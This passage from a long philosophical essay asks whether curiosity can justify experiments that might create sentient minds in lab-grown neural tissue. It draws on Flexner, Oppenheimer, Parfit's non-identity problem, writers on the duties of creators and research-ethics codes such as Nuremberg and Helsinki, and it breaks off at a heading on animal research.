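The classic defence of undirected research comes from Abraham Flexner, founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) recalls asking George Eastman, the photography magnate, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that the real credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the waves in the late 1880s. Neither had a practical use in mind, and in Flexner's view Marconi had added only the last technical detail.

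Another of his examples is Paul Ehrlich, who as a student in Strasbourg in the 1870s neglected his dissections and spent long hours at a microscope, covering his desk with spots of dye. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich answered "Ich probiere", roughly "I'm trying things out", and the professor let him carry on. A fellow student later applied Ehrlich's experiments to staining bacteria, which helped scientists tell them apart, and Ehrlich developed the stains that hospitals used every day to examine blood.

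Flexner concluded that curiosity "must be absolutely unhampered". He accepted that this would free "some harmless cranks" and waste some money, but thought the benefits of bacteriology far outweighed the waste involved in developing it. His argument depends on the cranks being harmless. Maxwell worked with equations and Ehrlich with dyes, so if their work had led nowhere, little would have been lost besides time and money. An experiment on a being that could suffer might seriously harm that being, whether or not anyone learned anything.

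Flexner also held that scientists are no more to blame for the use of their discoveries in war than for an earthquake or a flood. Chemists studied nitroglycerine, and politicians and soldiers chose to misuse explosives. This defence doesn't cover harm to the subject of an experiment, because the researcher causes that harm directly.

### Freedom to ask and freedom to act

The law also protects freedom of research. States agree to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity" in Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Scientific research is also to be "free of constraint" under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

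Neither freedom is absolute. The covenant lets states limit its rights by law to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. The Charter allows proportionate limits that serve the general interest or protect the rights of others, and its Article 3 bans one way of making a new person, reproductive cloning. A biological computer has no legal rights, so a government would probably have to appeal to the general interest to restrict work on one, as it can with experiments on animals.

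The philosophical case for free inquiry owes much to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true, and that if nobody challenges a true belief, people come to hold it as a prejudice or forget what it means. Kitcher points out that Mill based this argument on the freedom to pursue one's own good without depriving others of theirs. That freedom covers asking whether an assembloid could be conscious, or working out on paper what it would take. Mill's argument doesn't directly support building one that might suffer, because doing so affects another being.

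For some questions, however, creating a new mind may be the only way to get an answer, so limiting the method leaves them unanswered. This is a real loss, but scientists already accept it in other fields. Researchers who study nature and nurture may not breed children for experiments, and nobody thinks this takes away their freedom of inquiry. They study twins and adopted children instead, although they learn less that way.

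Kitcher goes further and argues that scientists should not investigate some questions. He considers research into whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less suited to a desirable role. In his example, the evidence is likely to be so unclear that a careful judge would give the claim a probability of about one half, but old prejudices lead most people to treat such evidence as near proof. If they come to believe the claim, they will withdraw help from the group, whereas evidence against it will improve little. The group can therefore expect to lose from the research. Kitcher thinks the duty to protect people who are already worse off is less controversial than any duty to seek the truth, and should take priority here. He still opposes a legal ban, because people would take it as a sign that officials were hiding an unwelcome truth.

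Aikin and Talisse find this proposal inadequate. They stress that research programmes need people and institutions to commit careers and money years in advance, which makes it hard to abandon the work whenever its likely social effects look bad. I think this is a reason to settle the ethical question before a programme starts.

Kitcher's argument applies only partly to the creation of minds. A being that could suffer in an experiment would resemble his disadvantaged group, since it would bear the harm and get none of the benefit. But he favors free inquiry when there is doubt, and it is very doubtful that present organoids feel anything, so his argument alone is no reason to stop work on them. His worry about bans doesn't apply either, because prohibiting a type of assembloid would not strengthen a prejudice against assembloids. Even the scientific faithful accept limits on methods, and a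 limit on creating minds is one, so its supporters don't have to show that the answer to a research question would be better left unknown.

### Responsibility for what one makes

Some writers think the old case for complete freedom of inquiry no longer fits science. In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer observed that this freedom was easy to support when people knew little and technology was weak. He compared a scientist challenging it to someone committing heresy, but asked whether inquiry itself should be exempt from inquiry.

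In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had changed the basis of ethics. Earlier moral theories dealt mainly with how people treat others near them in time and place. Because technology lets people affect distant generations and even alter human nature, he thought their responsibility had to grow with their power. According to Chorianopoulou, Jonas supported efforts to remove harmful mutations but was sceptical of genetic enhancement, partly because he thought people have no right to decide on behalf of their descendants.

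Jonas was mainly concerned with the future of humanity, so his argument covers organoids only by extension. It also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, but it does highlight how much control the maker of a mind would have. An engineer who built a sentient biological computer would decide what senses it had, what signals reached it and when it died. That position is closer to a parent's than to that of an astronomer, who has no influence over the star being observed. Curiosity would hardly excuse a parent who harmed a child.

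### "Technically sweet"

Curiosity can also affect how researchers judge their own work. The best-known testimony about this comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He gave it in April 1954 at the government hearing that cost him his security clearance, and *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints it.

In October 1949, a committee that Oppenheimer chaired unanimously opposed a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. He later testified that the members had objected because they did not like the weapon, "not that it couldn't be made". Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

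By early 1951 physicists had much better ideas about how to build the hydrogen bomb, many of them from Edward Teller. Oppenheimer said he found it hard to imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they learned later. In his judgement, people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and they leave the argument about how to use it until they have made it work. He said the same had happened with the atomic bomb.

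Oppenheimer was describing how he thought he and his colleagues behaved, though out of context the remark can sound like advice. The description is troubling because the better design made the weapon easier to build without answering Fermi and Rabi's objection.

This is one man's account, and he said that some of his colleagues would disagree with it. He also had a strategic reason for changing his mind, since he had come to think that the United States probably could not have stopped the Soviet Union from developing the bomb. And he was defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the programme, so he had a motive to make his opposition sound less firm. Still, an elegant solution can plausibly make people lose interest in an objection. Kitcher similarly expects that scientists drawn to the research he opposes will find ways to deny his premises, however sincerely they reflect.

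This is a good reason for someone other than the builder of a biological computer to judge whether the results would justify the risk, and to do so before the first impressive demonstration.

### Who bears the cost

A scientist who spends ten years of her own life on a problem that interests nobody else needs no justification beyond curiosity. She bears the burden herself, and she can stop when she likes.

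If research burdens other people, their informed consent can largely justify it. A volunteer may lie in a brain scanner for an afternoon because she too is curious about the result. But curiosity doesn't entitle researchers to the help of people who would rather not take part. Jonas argued in an essay on medical experiments that people have no obligation to volunteer except in widespread emergencies. The case for such an obligation is even weaker when the study has no medical purpose.

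A sentient assembloid could not understand an experiment, agree to it or leave. The cell donor could consent to the use of the cells, but not on behalf of a mind that later grew from them. Some procedures are acceptable without the patient's consent, such as dental work on small children or surgery on animals. But these are meant to benefit the patient, while an exploratory experiment usually offers its subject no benefit.

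Freedom of inquiry protects researchers' right to ask the question, but it can't justify an experiment that might create a new mind. The value of the knowledge is a reason to do the experiment, but it has to outweigh any harm to the new being, which wouldn't share in that knowledge. This is plausible if the harm is slight or very unlikely, and much less plausible if the harm is serious. Possible unplanned benefits are a better reason because they could include relief for people who are ill, though their weight depends on how likely they are. Existing rules for research on people and animals turn such judgements into detailed requirements.

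### What a result is worth

Decision theorists can measure the practical benefit of an experiment by its value of information, which is how much better the best choice is expected to turn out when made with the result than without it. An experiment has value in this sense only if at least one possible result would change what someone does.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a severe form of epilepsy, and the standard drug stops seizures in 500 of them. A new drug would stop seizures in either 700 or 300, and doctors think there is a 40% chance that it would be 700. On average, they expect the new drug to help 460 patients (0.4 × 700 + 0.6 × 300), so without more evidence they stay with the standard one.

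Researchers could first test the new drug on assembloids grown from patients' cells. If the test were always right, the doctors would switch in the 40% of cases where the new drug is better and otherwise keep the current treatment. They would help 580 patients on average (0.4 × 700 + 0.6 × 500), a gain of 80.

A real test would make mistakes. If it were right 80% of the time, whether or not the new drug was better, it would favour the new drug 44% of the time. In those cases the doctors would switch and help about 591 patients on average. In the other 56% they would keep the standard drug and help 500. The overall average would be 540.

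| Accuracy of the test | Patients helped, on average | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 500 | – |
| 60% | 500 | 0 |
| 80% | 540 | 40 |
| 100% | 580 | 80 |

The test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, even though the doctors would learn something from it. A favourable result would raise the chance that the new drug is better from 40% to 50%, but at 50% each drug is equally likely to be the better one, so the doctors would have no reason to switch. Organoid research could have the same problem, because a result in tissue may be only a weak guide to what happens in a patient.

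Now suppose that researchers connect the same kind of assembloid to a game for six months to see what it does, and that no result would change a treatment, a regulation or the choice of a later experiment. The value of information is then zero, however surprising the outcome. The work could be justified only by the knowledge itself, the chance of an unforeseen use, and side benefits such as training and better equipment, which researchers could often get from less worrying tissue. If both experiments carried the same small risk of making something suffer, the drug test would have 40 patients to weigh against that risk. Even that might not justify the test, but the case for the game experiment would be much weaker.

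Many exploratory studies would do better than this, because choosing the next experiment is also a decision. A survey of how organoids respond to different pulses might show which kind to use in the drug test, and its value would come from making that test more accurate. Researchers could show that a study has this kind of value by writing down in advance what they would do differently after each plausible result. An experiment that revealed whether such tissue feels anything could be worth even more, since it would affect how people treated all similar tissue. But current tests for consciousness can't determine that from the data.

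### Uses that turn up later

Defenders of exploratory work can reply that no one can list in advance every decision an experiment might inform. Hertz was not thinking about radio, and Ehrlich was not thinking about hospital blood tests. This is a fair objection to counting the practical value of the game experiment as exactly zero, but it doesn't show how far above zero it should be.

Flexner's examples can't show how often exploratory research proves useful, because he traced great discoveries back to curious people rather than counting how many curious people made useful discoveries. His list could look much the same whether one exploratory project in ten eventually proved useful or one in ten thousand. Flexner didn't claim to have shown how often it happens, and he denied that everything done in laboratories would turn out to have a use.

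It also matters how much more likely the experiment is to produce a benefit than a safer one. Suppose the game experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a treatment that helps 10,000 people, so it would help 10 people on average. If the same work with a simulated network has an 8 in 10,000 chance, it would help 8 on average. Putting the assembloid at risk would then help 2 more people on average. The difference may be even smaller if researchers could wait for a safer method that would lead to the same treatment.

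Anyone who counts the unplanned benefits of curiosity-driven research has to count the unplanned harms too. In 1939 Flexner praised Rutherford and Bohr for studying the atom "out of sheer curiosity" and releasing forces that might transform human life. Six years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The argument that research may later prove useful works best as a reason to support curiosity-driven research in general. Almost any project might turn out to be useful, so that possibility alone gives no reason to choose one that could make something suffer over one that couldn't. Researchers who want to choose the riskier project need evidence that it is more likely to be useful, or an argument that the knowledge is worth the risk even if it is never used.

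## Can a mind be wronged by an experiment it owes its existence to?

It makes sense to weigh an experiment's value against the suffering of the mind it creates only if that suffering counts against the experiment. The researchers could argue that it doesn't, because the mind would never have existed without the experiment. If its life is good on the whole, they could say, the mind has gained from their work and has nothing to complain about.

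One argument holds that an experiment can't wrong a mind that wouldn't exist without it. The argument is about possible future minds, so nobody could make it about an experiment on an existing person or animal. If it succeeds, even slight curiosity could justify a good deal of suffering, as long as the mind's life also contained enough pleasure. Philosophers have worked out most of the argument by thinking about children.

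### The non-identity problem

Everyone grew from a particular egg and sperm. If a couple had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have met and they would have had a different child. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Time-Dependence Claim in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In one of Parfit's examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start, though his life is still worth living. Most people think she should have waited. But if she had, this boy would never have existed, and some other child would have had the better start. So it is hard to see how she made things worse for the son she had.

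This is a problem because many people find it obvious that, in Parfit's words, "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls this the person-affecting intuition. The girl's choice seems to be bad for nobody, so the principle implies it isn't wrong, yet it still seems wrong.

Courts have faced the same difficulty in "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which a child born with a serious disorder claims that doctors negligently failed to warn the parents, who might otherwise have had a different child. Most courts reject these claims, because the child must show that the negligence left them worse off, and without it the child would not exist.

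### Ten days of distress

Suppose a laboratory can make a mind now or wait a month for a better method. Mind A, made now, would live for 100 days and spend 10 of them in distress. Mind B, made later, would live for 100 days with no distress. The distress comes from a flaw in the present method, so A cannot exist without the distress.

If each good day has a value of 1 and each day of distress a value of −3, A's life is worth 60 (90 − 30) and B's is worth 100. These values are arbitrary, but A's life is worth living as long as a day of distress is less than nine times as bad as a good day is good. If it were twelve times as bad, A's life would be worth −30, and the researchers could no longer claim that A had gained from their work.

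If A's welfare is 60, it is hard to find anyone the laboratory harmed by making A. Harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and A would not exist if the laboratory had waited. If non-existence counts as zero, A has gained 60. The philosopher David Heyd thinks no one can compare a life with never existing, in which case A is neither better nor worse off. The laboratory didn't harm B either, because B never exists.

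Heyd accepts that even a life of pure misery does not harm the person who lives it, if that person would otherwise never have existed. David Boonin applies the argument only to lives worth living. He thinks people condemn choices like the girl's because they are used to cases in which someone with a poor life has been made worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people who understand the difference still think such choices are wrong.

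The researchers' defence also assumes that A and B are different minds. This is less obvious in a laboratory, which could grow both from one frozen line of stem cells. Wolf argues in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* that the same child could have been born either healthy or impaired. If A and B were also the same mind, the laboratory would have given it a worse life than it could have had. David Velleman notes in *Persons in Prospect* that philosophers disagree about whether the same egg and sperm would produce the same person regardless of what happened afterwards. But a laboratory could grow two assembloids from one cell line at the same time, and one might be in distress while the other was not. They would be two minds, like identical twins, so having the same cells can't be enough to make A and B the same mind.

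The assumption that A could not exist without the distress matters more, because it would be false in many experiments. If the distress came from how researchers stimulated A after making it, they could have made the same mind without stimulating it that way. The stimulation would then leave A worse off than it could have been, which is harm in the ordinary sense. This is true even if the researchers made A only because they planned to run the whole experiment, since A already exists when the stimulation starts and they can still choose not to go ahead. The non-identity problem is therefore no defence for suffering that they could prevent after A exists.

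### The procreative asymmetry

Most people think the prospect of a miserable life is a strong reason not to create it, but few think the prospect of a happy life gives anyone a duty to create it. A couple who stay childless wrong nobody, however happy their children would have been. The philosopher Jeff McMahan called this pair of claims the asymmetry. Jan Narveson had earlier made much the same point, saying that people favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

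The two claims are hard to defend together, because if future misery counts against creating someone, it is unclear why future happiness doesn't count in favour. Some philosophers answer that only beings who will actually exist matter, but then whether a being matters depends on the choice being judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that a happy being's loss has no moral significance if it occurs only in a future where that being never exists, whereas a miserable being suffers in a future where it does exist. Someone who doubts the asymmetry could fairly reply that this describes the difference without explaining why it matters.

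If the asymmetry is correct, a laboratory that makes neither A nor B wrongs no one and loses only the knowledge the experiment would have produced. The researchers can't count A's 90 good days as a benefit of the experiment, but they can weigh them against the bad days when judging whether A's life would be worth living. Otherwise it would be wrong to create any life that contained a moment of pain, which would rule out having children.

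Without the asymmetry, people might have a duty to create minds. The Prindle Institute's *Toward an Ethical Theory of Consciousness for AI* discusses Davies's suggestion that machines might one day produce happiness more efficiently than living creatures, in which case people might have to create as much artificial happiness as possible. Anyone who defends an experiment on the grounds that the mind it creates is happy should explain why they aren't obliged to create as many such minds as they can.

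### Worse, but for nobody

One reply to the researchers is to give up the person-affecting intuition. The world contains a life worth 100 if the laboratory makes B and a life worth 60 if it makes A, so making A is worse even though it is worse for no one.

This is most convincing when the number of minds stays the same. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one with the lower quality of life is worse. He later wrote in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* that the hardest questions come from cases in which the number of people differs. Suppose the laboratory could also make two minds like A.

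| View | A or B? | A or no mind? | Two minds like A, or one B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting, with harm measured against non-existence | Neither is worse | Neither is worse | Neither is worse |
| Total (add up the value of all lives) | B, by 100 to 60 | A, by 60 to 0 | Two like A, by 120 to 100 |
| Critical level (subtract 70 from each life, then add up) | B, by 30 to −10 | No mind, by 0 to −10 | One B, by 30 to −20 |

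On the total view, two minds that each have ten days of distress are better than one that has none. The same view implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast number of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very good ones.

Critical-level views avoid some versions of this by counting a life as an improvement only if it is good enough. But they also have an odd result. With a critical level of 70, eight minds like A would score −80, while a single mind whose life was worth −5 would score −75. On this view, it would be better to create the single mind, even though its life is not worth living and the other eight lives are.

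Averaging the value of lives favours B over any number of minds like A. But it also implies that creating a happy being is wrong whenever those who already exist are happier.

This reply gives the laboratory a good reason to wait for B. But it doesn't show that the laboratory wronged A, only that it could have brought about something better. On the total view, a laboratory that could not make B would improve the world by making A.

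### Harm without being worse off

Seana Shiffrin argues that someone can be harmed without ending up worse off overall. If someone drops you a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, it has harmed you, even if the gold is worth far more than the injury costs you.

Shiffrin distinguishes harming people to save them from something worse from harming them to give them an extra benefit. A surgeon may cut open an unconscious patient to save her life, but nobody may break a stranger's arm without permission to make him rich. Creating A is like breaking the stranger's arm, because A was in no danger before it existed. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that causing someone to be in a bad state, such as pain, harms them even if they would not otherwise have been better off.

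If Shiffrin and Harman are right, the ten days of distress harm A even if nobody could ever have made B. Parfit doubted that harm in this sense matters morally when the person is no worse off. David Wasserman suggests that a hardship might seem a "perfectly acceptable price to pay" for a life that someone could not have without it.

The argument also seems to count against having almost any child, since nearly every child will feel pain at some time. Some philosophers therefore set a minimum for the life a child can expect. Bonnie Steinbock thinks parents treat a child unfairly if the child's life has no reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. People know roughly what this means for a child, but nobody knows what a decent life would be for an assembloid, which might have no relationships and not miss them.

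Even without a minimum, Shiffrin's argument gives a reason against making A, though other reasons could outweigh it. The reason would be stronger for ten days of severe distress than for a few seconds of mild discomfort, which seems right.

### What creators owe

Making a mind can also create duties toward it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, consider artificial beings with humanlike reasoning and a humanlike capacity for joy and suffering. They argue that the creators would owe these beings more than people ordinarily owe human strangers, because the creators would be responsible for the beings' existence and probably for many of their features, such as how happy they normally were. They compare this relationship to that of a parent to a child or, where the creator controls the being's whole world, a god to its creatures. Witkowski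 and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, similarly deny that owing their existence to people makes artificial living systems matter less.

A laboratory that makes a mind takes on a duty to care for it, and this gives a way around the non-identity problem. If the researchers already know that they will neglect that duty, they act wrongly whether or not the mind would have been better off never existing. A man who takes out a loan knowing that he won't repay it acts wrongly for the same reason, because he takes on an obligation that he intends to break. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) make a related argument about children in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* They think existence rarely counts as a harm in the strict sense, so they base their objection to having children in terrible conditions on the responsibilities of parents.

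If the laboratory could not prevent A's distress, a duty to protect A would have to include not creating A. David Archard argues in *Wrongful Life* that knowingly creating a child who cannot enjoy a right violates that right. Parfit answers that a person who is glad to be alive may in effect waive the right, much as doctors assume an unconscious patient would agree to emergency surgery. Velleman replies that being glad to be born does not waive a child's right to good enough circumstances.

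An enslaved couple whose child is sure to be born into slavery is also a difficult case for arguments from rights. The child's rights will be violated, but it seems harsh to say that the couple did wrong by having the child. The researchers' position is different because they can avoid the problem by waiting a month.

In *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, Basl sees nothing intrinsically wrong with creating a conscious being if its makers treat it properly, but they may not. In Basl's example, scientists inject human stem cells into the brains of guppies to make better subjects for Parkinson's research. They hope the fish will develop brains much more like ours, but plan to look after them like ordinary guppies. If the experiment works, the scientists will owe the fish far more than that. A laboratory that treated a sentient assembloid like any other tissue culture would make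 the same mistake.

Basl concludes that there is a presumption against research that is likely enough both to create a being that matters morally and to lead to its mistreatment. Researchers could overcome the presumption by showing that the chance of creating such a being is extremely low, or by taking care to find out what is good and bad for it. Very valuable research might also justify harming the being, as some people think it justifies harming animals. Utilitarians would accept this more readily than followers of Kant would.

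Basl doesn't discuss the non-identity problem, but it barely weakens his argument, which is mainly about how people treat a being that already exists. He advises assuming that the chance of creating consciousness is fairly high, because researchers who want to create it will choose methods they expect to work. This advice applies less well to biological computers, since companies that want a computer, or doctors who want a model of a disease, aren't trying to create consciousness.

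### Creation as a means

An act can wrong someone and still leave them better off. James Woodward gives the example of a ticket agent who refuses to sell a man a plane ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved the man's life, but the agent still wronged him.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave, in return for $50,000. The child has a hard life that is still worth living, and without the contract the couple would almost certainly have had a different child or none. Kavka thought the couple acted outrageously, and he proposed extending Kant's rule against treating people merely as means to cover bringing them into existence as well.

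The word "merely" allows for mixed motives. Parents may want a child partly so that someone will take over the farm, and there is nothing wrong with this if they also care about the child for its own sake. Researchers who make a mind to learn from it could care about it too. A good test is whether they would change or stop the experiment for the mind's sake even if that spoiled the results.

Kant's rule protects rational beings, so it might not cover an assembloid that could feel distress but could not reason. Some Kantian philosophers extend similar protections to animals, and their arguments might also apply to sentient tissue.

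Motives probably cannot settle the matter either. Suppose one laboratory makes B, which never suffers, only for the data, and another makes A, which suffers for ten days, with real concern for its welfare. If motives were decisive, the first laboratory would have wronged B and the second might not have wronged A, which seems the wrong way round.

An account based on exploitation does better because it also considers who benefits and who bears the burdens. The researchers gain knowledge from A's distress, which is unfair in a way that gaining it from B's contented life is not. The account also explains why the enslaved couple don't wrong their child, since they aren't taking unfair advantage of it.

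### Ending the experiment

People who create a mind might claim the right to end its life when it becomes inconvenient, because it owes that life to them. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot with a humanlike mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, the owner tells it to be grateful for the time it has had.

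Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the robot's owner with a couple, Ana and Vijay, who raise a happy son until his ninth birthday and then kill him painlessly so that they can afford a boat. The couple would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. This doesn't excuse them, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would not excuse the owner either. They limit this conclusion to beings with humanlike minds that expect to go on living. They are less sure about a steer that a rancher raises happily and then kills for meat.

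An assembloid would presumably have no plans or expectations, so killing it painlessly would not frustrate any. It would still deprive the assembloid of any good experiences it would otherwise have had. Philosophers disagree about whether a painless death wrongs a creature with no idea of its own future, and they would probably disagree about an assembloid for the same reasons.

The order of good and bad days also matters. If A's distress came in its last ten days, stopping on day 90 would leave it with a life worth 90 instead of 60, so ending the experiment early would be better for A. If the distress came in the first ten days, stopping on day 10 would leave A with a life worth −30, and it would need another 30 good days to bring the total to zero. Researchers who defend creating A by saying its life is good overall therefore have to keep it alive long enough to make that true.

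The Prindle Institute's article raises the possibility that people would have to keep a conscious program running forever. The burden would be smaller for living tissue, since the cells in today's devices last only a few months. But someone would still have to pay for their upkeep after a grant ran out or a customer lost interest.

The question is more complicated for software because software can be copied. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that if a being splits into five nearly identical ones, killing one of them ten minutes later is less of a tragedy than killing a unique being. No one can copy a living assembloid like this, so its makers could not use this argument to excuse switching it off.

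### Minds made not to suffer or to welcome their use

Researchers might avoid some of these objections by making a mind that cannot feel pain. Shimon Edelman notes in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) that some conscious states are unpleasant in natural minds for evolutionary reasons. A mind in a dish has no body to protect, so it might not need pain for the reasons animals do.

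But living neurons also evolved, and engineers can't simply leave out what they dislike. They could remove the sodium channel that people need to feel pain, as Kim and colleagues did in their assembloid, but people born without it can still feel frightened or lonely. A mind without the channel might also suffer in these ways.

A more drastic option would be to make a mind that is conscious but not sentient, such as Basl's imagined being that experiences only colours. Its life can't go better or worse, so nobody can wrong it by choosing which colours it sees. If engineers could reliably make such a mind, making one would avoid nearly all of these objections. B, by contrast, has good days, so its makers could still harm it by depriving it of them. Neither mind would be much use for studying pain or depression, because the suffering may be part of what researchers want to understand.

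Researchers might also create a mind that wants to be used. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, diners meet an animal that was bred to want to be eaten and cheerfully recommends parts of its own body. A biological computer that enjoyed its experiments would at least have a better life than one that hated them, which is a reason to prefer making the first kind.

A mind can enjoy an experiment without consenting to it. Consent matters partly because a person could have refused, and researchers who design a mind to agree have removed that possibility for their own benefit. If Kavka's couple had found a way to make their child enjoy slavery, they would have spared the child some misery but still created a slave. A mind that lost nothing by being used would have a much weaker complaint than one that had learned to welcome things that were bad for it.

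Designing a mind to react happily to everything could also hide mistreatment, because people would be less likely to notice when something was wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend designing artificial beings so that people's emotional reactions to them fit their real moral status.

### How far the comparison with parents goes

Parents also create people without their consent, since nobody can ask permission of someone who does not exist yet. If lack of consent by itself made creation wrong, having children would be wrong. Parents also expose their children to far worse than ten days of distress, including decades of illness. Anyone who accepts ordinary parenthood but objects to making A has to find some other difference between the two.

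Researchers differ from parents partly in how much suffering they can prevent. Parents can't prevent all of life's ordinary pains, and a child born a year later would feel much the same ones. Researchers can often avoid a source of distress by redesigning the work or waiting.

Parents also know far more about what they are creating than researchers do. They have been children themselves, and a baby cries when something hurts. Researchers have no comparable experience to draw on, and an assembloid in distress might give no sign that anyone could recognise.

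A child usually grows up, forms its own aims and leaves home. Until then, relatives, teachers and courts can step in if its parents treat it badly. A mind in a dish would depend on its makers for its whole life, and an outsider might never learn that it was suffering.

Prospective parents and researchers also have different interests at stake. Having children is among the most important things many people will ever do, and philosophers who defend a right to procreate appeal to this. Researchers who give up an exploratory experiment usually lose much less, and they can study something else.

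A laboratory could act more like a parent by making someone outside the project responsible for the mind's welfare and by paying for its care after the experiment. Its researchers would also have to put the mind's welfare ahead of their own plans, as good parents do for their children, even if that meant stopping the experiment just as the results became interesting.

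## How do the rules for experiments on people, animals and embryos treat curiosity?

Ethics committees and regulators have spent decades deciding when researchers may put another being at risk to learn something. They did not write their rules for biological computers, but many of the subjects they protect, like a mind in a dish, cannot agree to an experiment or leave it. The rules differ a good deal in how much weight they give to curiosity. European law accepts it as a reason for using a mouse if the harm is not too great, while in the United States it is no longer a good enough reason to infect a chimpanzee with hepatitis.

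### People

In 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its judgment listed ten conditions for experiments on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first is that the subject must consent voluntarily. The second is that the experiment should promise "fruitful results for the good of society" that no other method could provide, and should not be "random and unnecessary in nature". Another is that the risk should never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies.

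Someone who experimented on people only to see what happened would probably break the Code's second condition. But idle curiosity was not the main thing wrong with the camp experiments. Doctors at Dachau kept prisoners in freezing water partly to find out how to save airmen who came down in cold seas. That practical aim did not excuse what the doctors did to them without consent. The Code requires both consent and a useful purpose.

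The judges said that nobody should run an experiment that is likely to kill or disable its subjects, except "perhaps" where the doctors who run it are also subjects.

Doctors' organisations later wrote a fuller set of principles, the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki*, which dates from 1964 and was last revised in October 2024. It states that the main purpose of medical research is to produce knowledge that helps people understand disease, improve care and advance health, but that this purpose can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individual participant. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards* explains that the working group kept this restriction because of Nazi war crimes and other medical abuses, even though it was broadening the list of purposes to include public health.

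The Declaration of Helsinki allows a study only if the importance of its objective outweighs the risks and burdens to participants. *The social value of clinical research* points out that this is a weaker requirement than the Nuremberg Code's. The Code requires a study to be worth doing before anyone weighs its risks. The version of the Declaration in force when the paper was published only required importance to outweigh risk, so a futile study with almost no risk could pass. The 2024 revision narrows the gap by requiring a design that is likely to produce valuable knowledge and avoid waste.

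An early draft of that revision went further and made "social value" the ultimate goal of research on people. *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research* (Kurihara, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reports that the World Medical Association dropped the phrase after some people called it vague in a public consultation. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which writes guidelines for applying the Declaration in poorer countries, had already made social value a condition in 2016. Under its guidelines, good science is necessary for social value but not sufficient. Their example is a "seeding trial", which a drug company runs mainly to get doctors into the habit of prescribing its product. A demonstration on sentient tissue meant mainly to attract customers would lack social value for the same reason.

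*What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) sets out seven requirements for clinical research, the first of which is value. A study can meet this requirement by testing a treatment, doing the groundwork for one, or testing a hypothesis that could produce important knowledge about how the human body is built or works, even if nobody can use that knowledge yet. Pure science therefore qualifies, but a study of a "trifling hypothesis" does not. Nor does a study whose results apply to nobody beyond its participants, repeat what is already proven, or are unlikely to reach other people. A company that put people at risk and kept the results to itself would therefore fail the requirement.

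Emanuel and colleagues justify the requirement on two grounds, because money for research is limited and because people should not face possible harm unless society or science might benefit. They also require a clear objective and a method that can reach it. They reject the defence that a study with too few subjects might become useful if combined with studies nobody has planned, because in their view the ethics of a study can't depend on research that others might do later. This is a strict answer to the argument that exploratory work may turn out to be useful, though they were writing about sample sizes and not about curiosity in general.

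In Relias Media's *NIH's 7 principles relating to clinical research ethics*, Christine Grady recalls an expert on research ethics telling her about a nightmare in which a colleague announced that he had successfully transplanted an appendix. The operation would be a technical achievement, but people live perfectly well without an appendix, so it is hard to see why anyone should undergo surgery to find out whether it can be done. One can also ask whether many demonstrations with living neurons are worth doing just to show that they are possible.

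*Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* describes a consensus among scholars that research on people must have social value, but Alan Wertheimer and David Resnik have argued that the usual justifications for this requirement fail. *In Defense of a Social Value Requirement for Clinical Research* (Wendler and Rid, 2017) defends the requirement against their arguments. The sceptics have a point about competent adults, who may take larger risks for a wage or for fun without showing that society gains, but only because those adults can consent.

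The World Medical Association sets a much tighter limit on research with people who cannot consent, such as young children or unconscious patients. The research must either be likely to benefit them personally or involve only minimal risk and burden. This limit on risk stays the same however important the knowledge is. A legal representative must also agree on their behalf. If a participant who can't give full consent can still object, the researchers should respect the objection.

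### Animals

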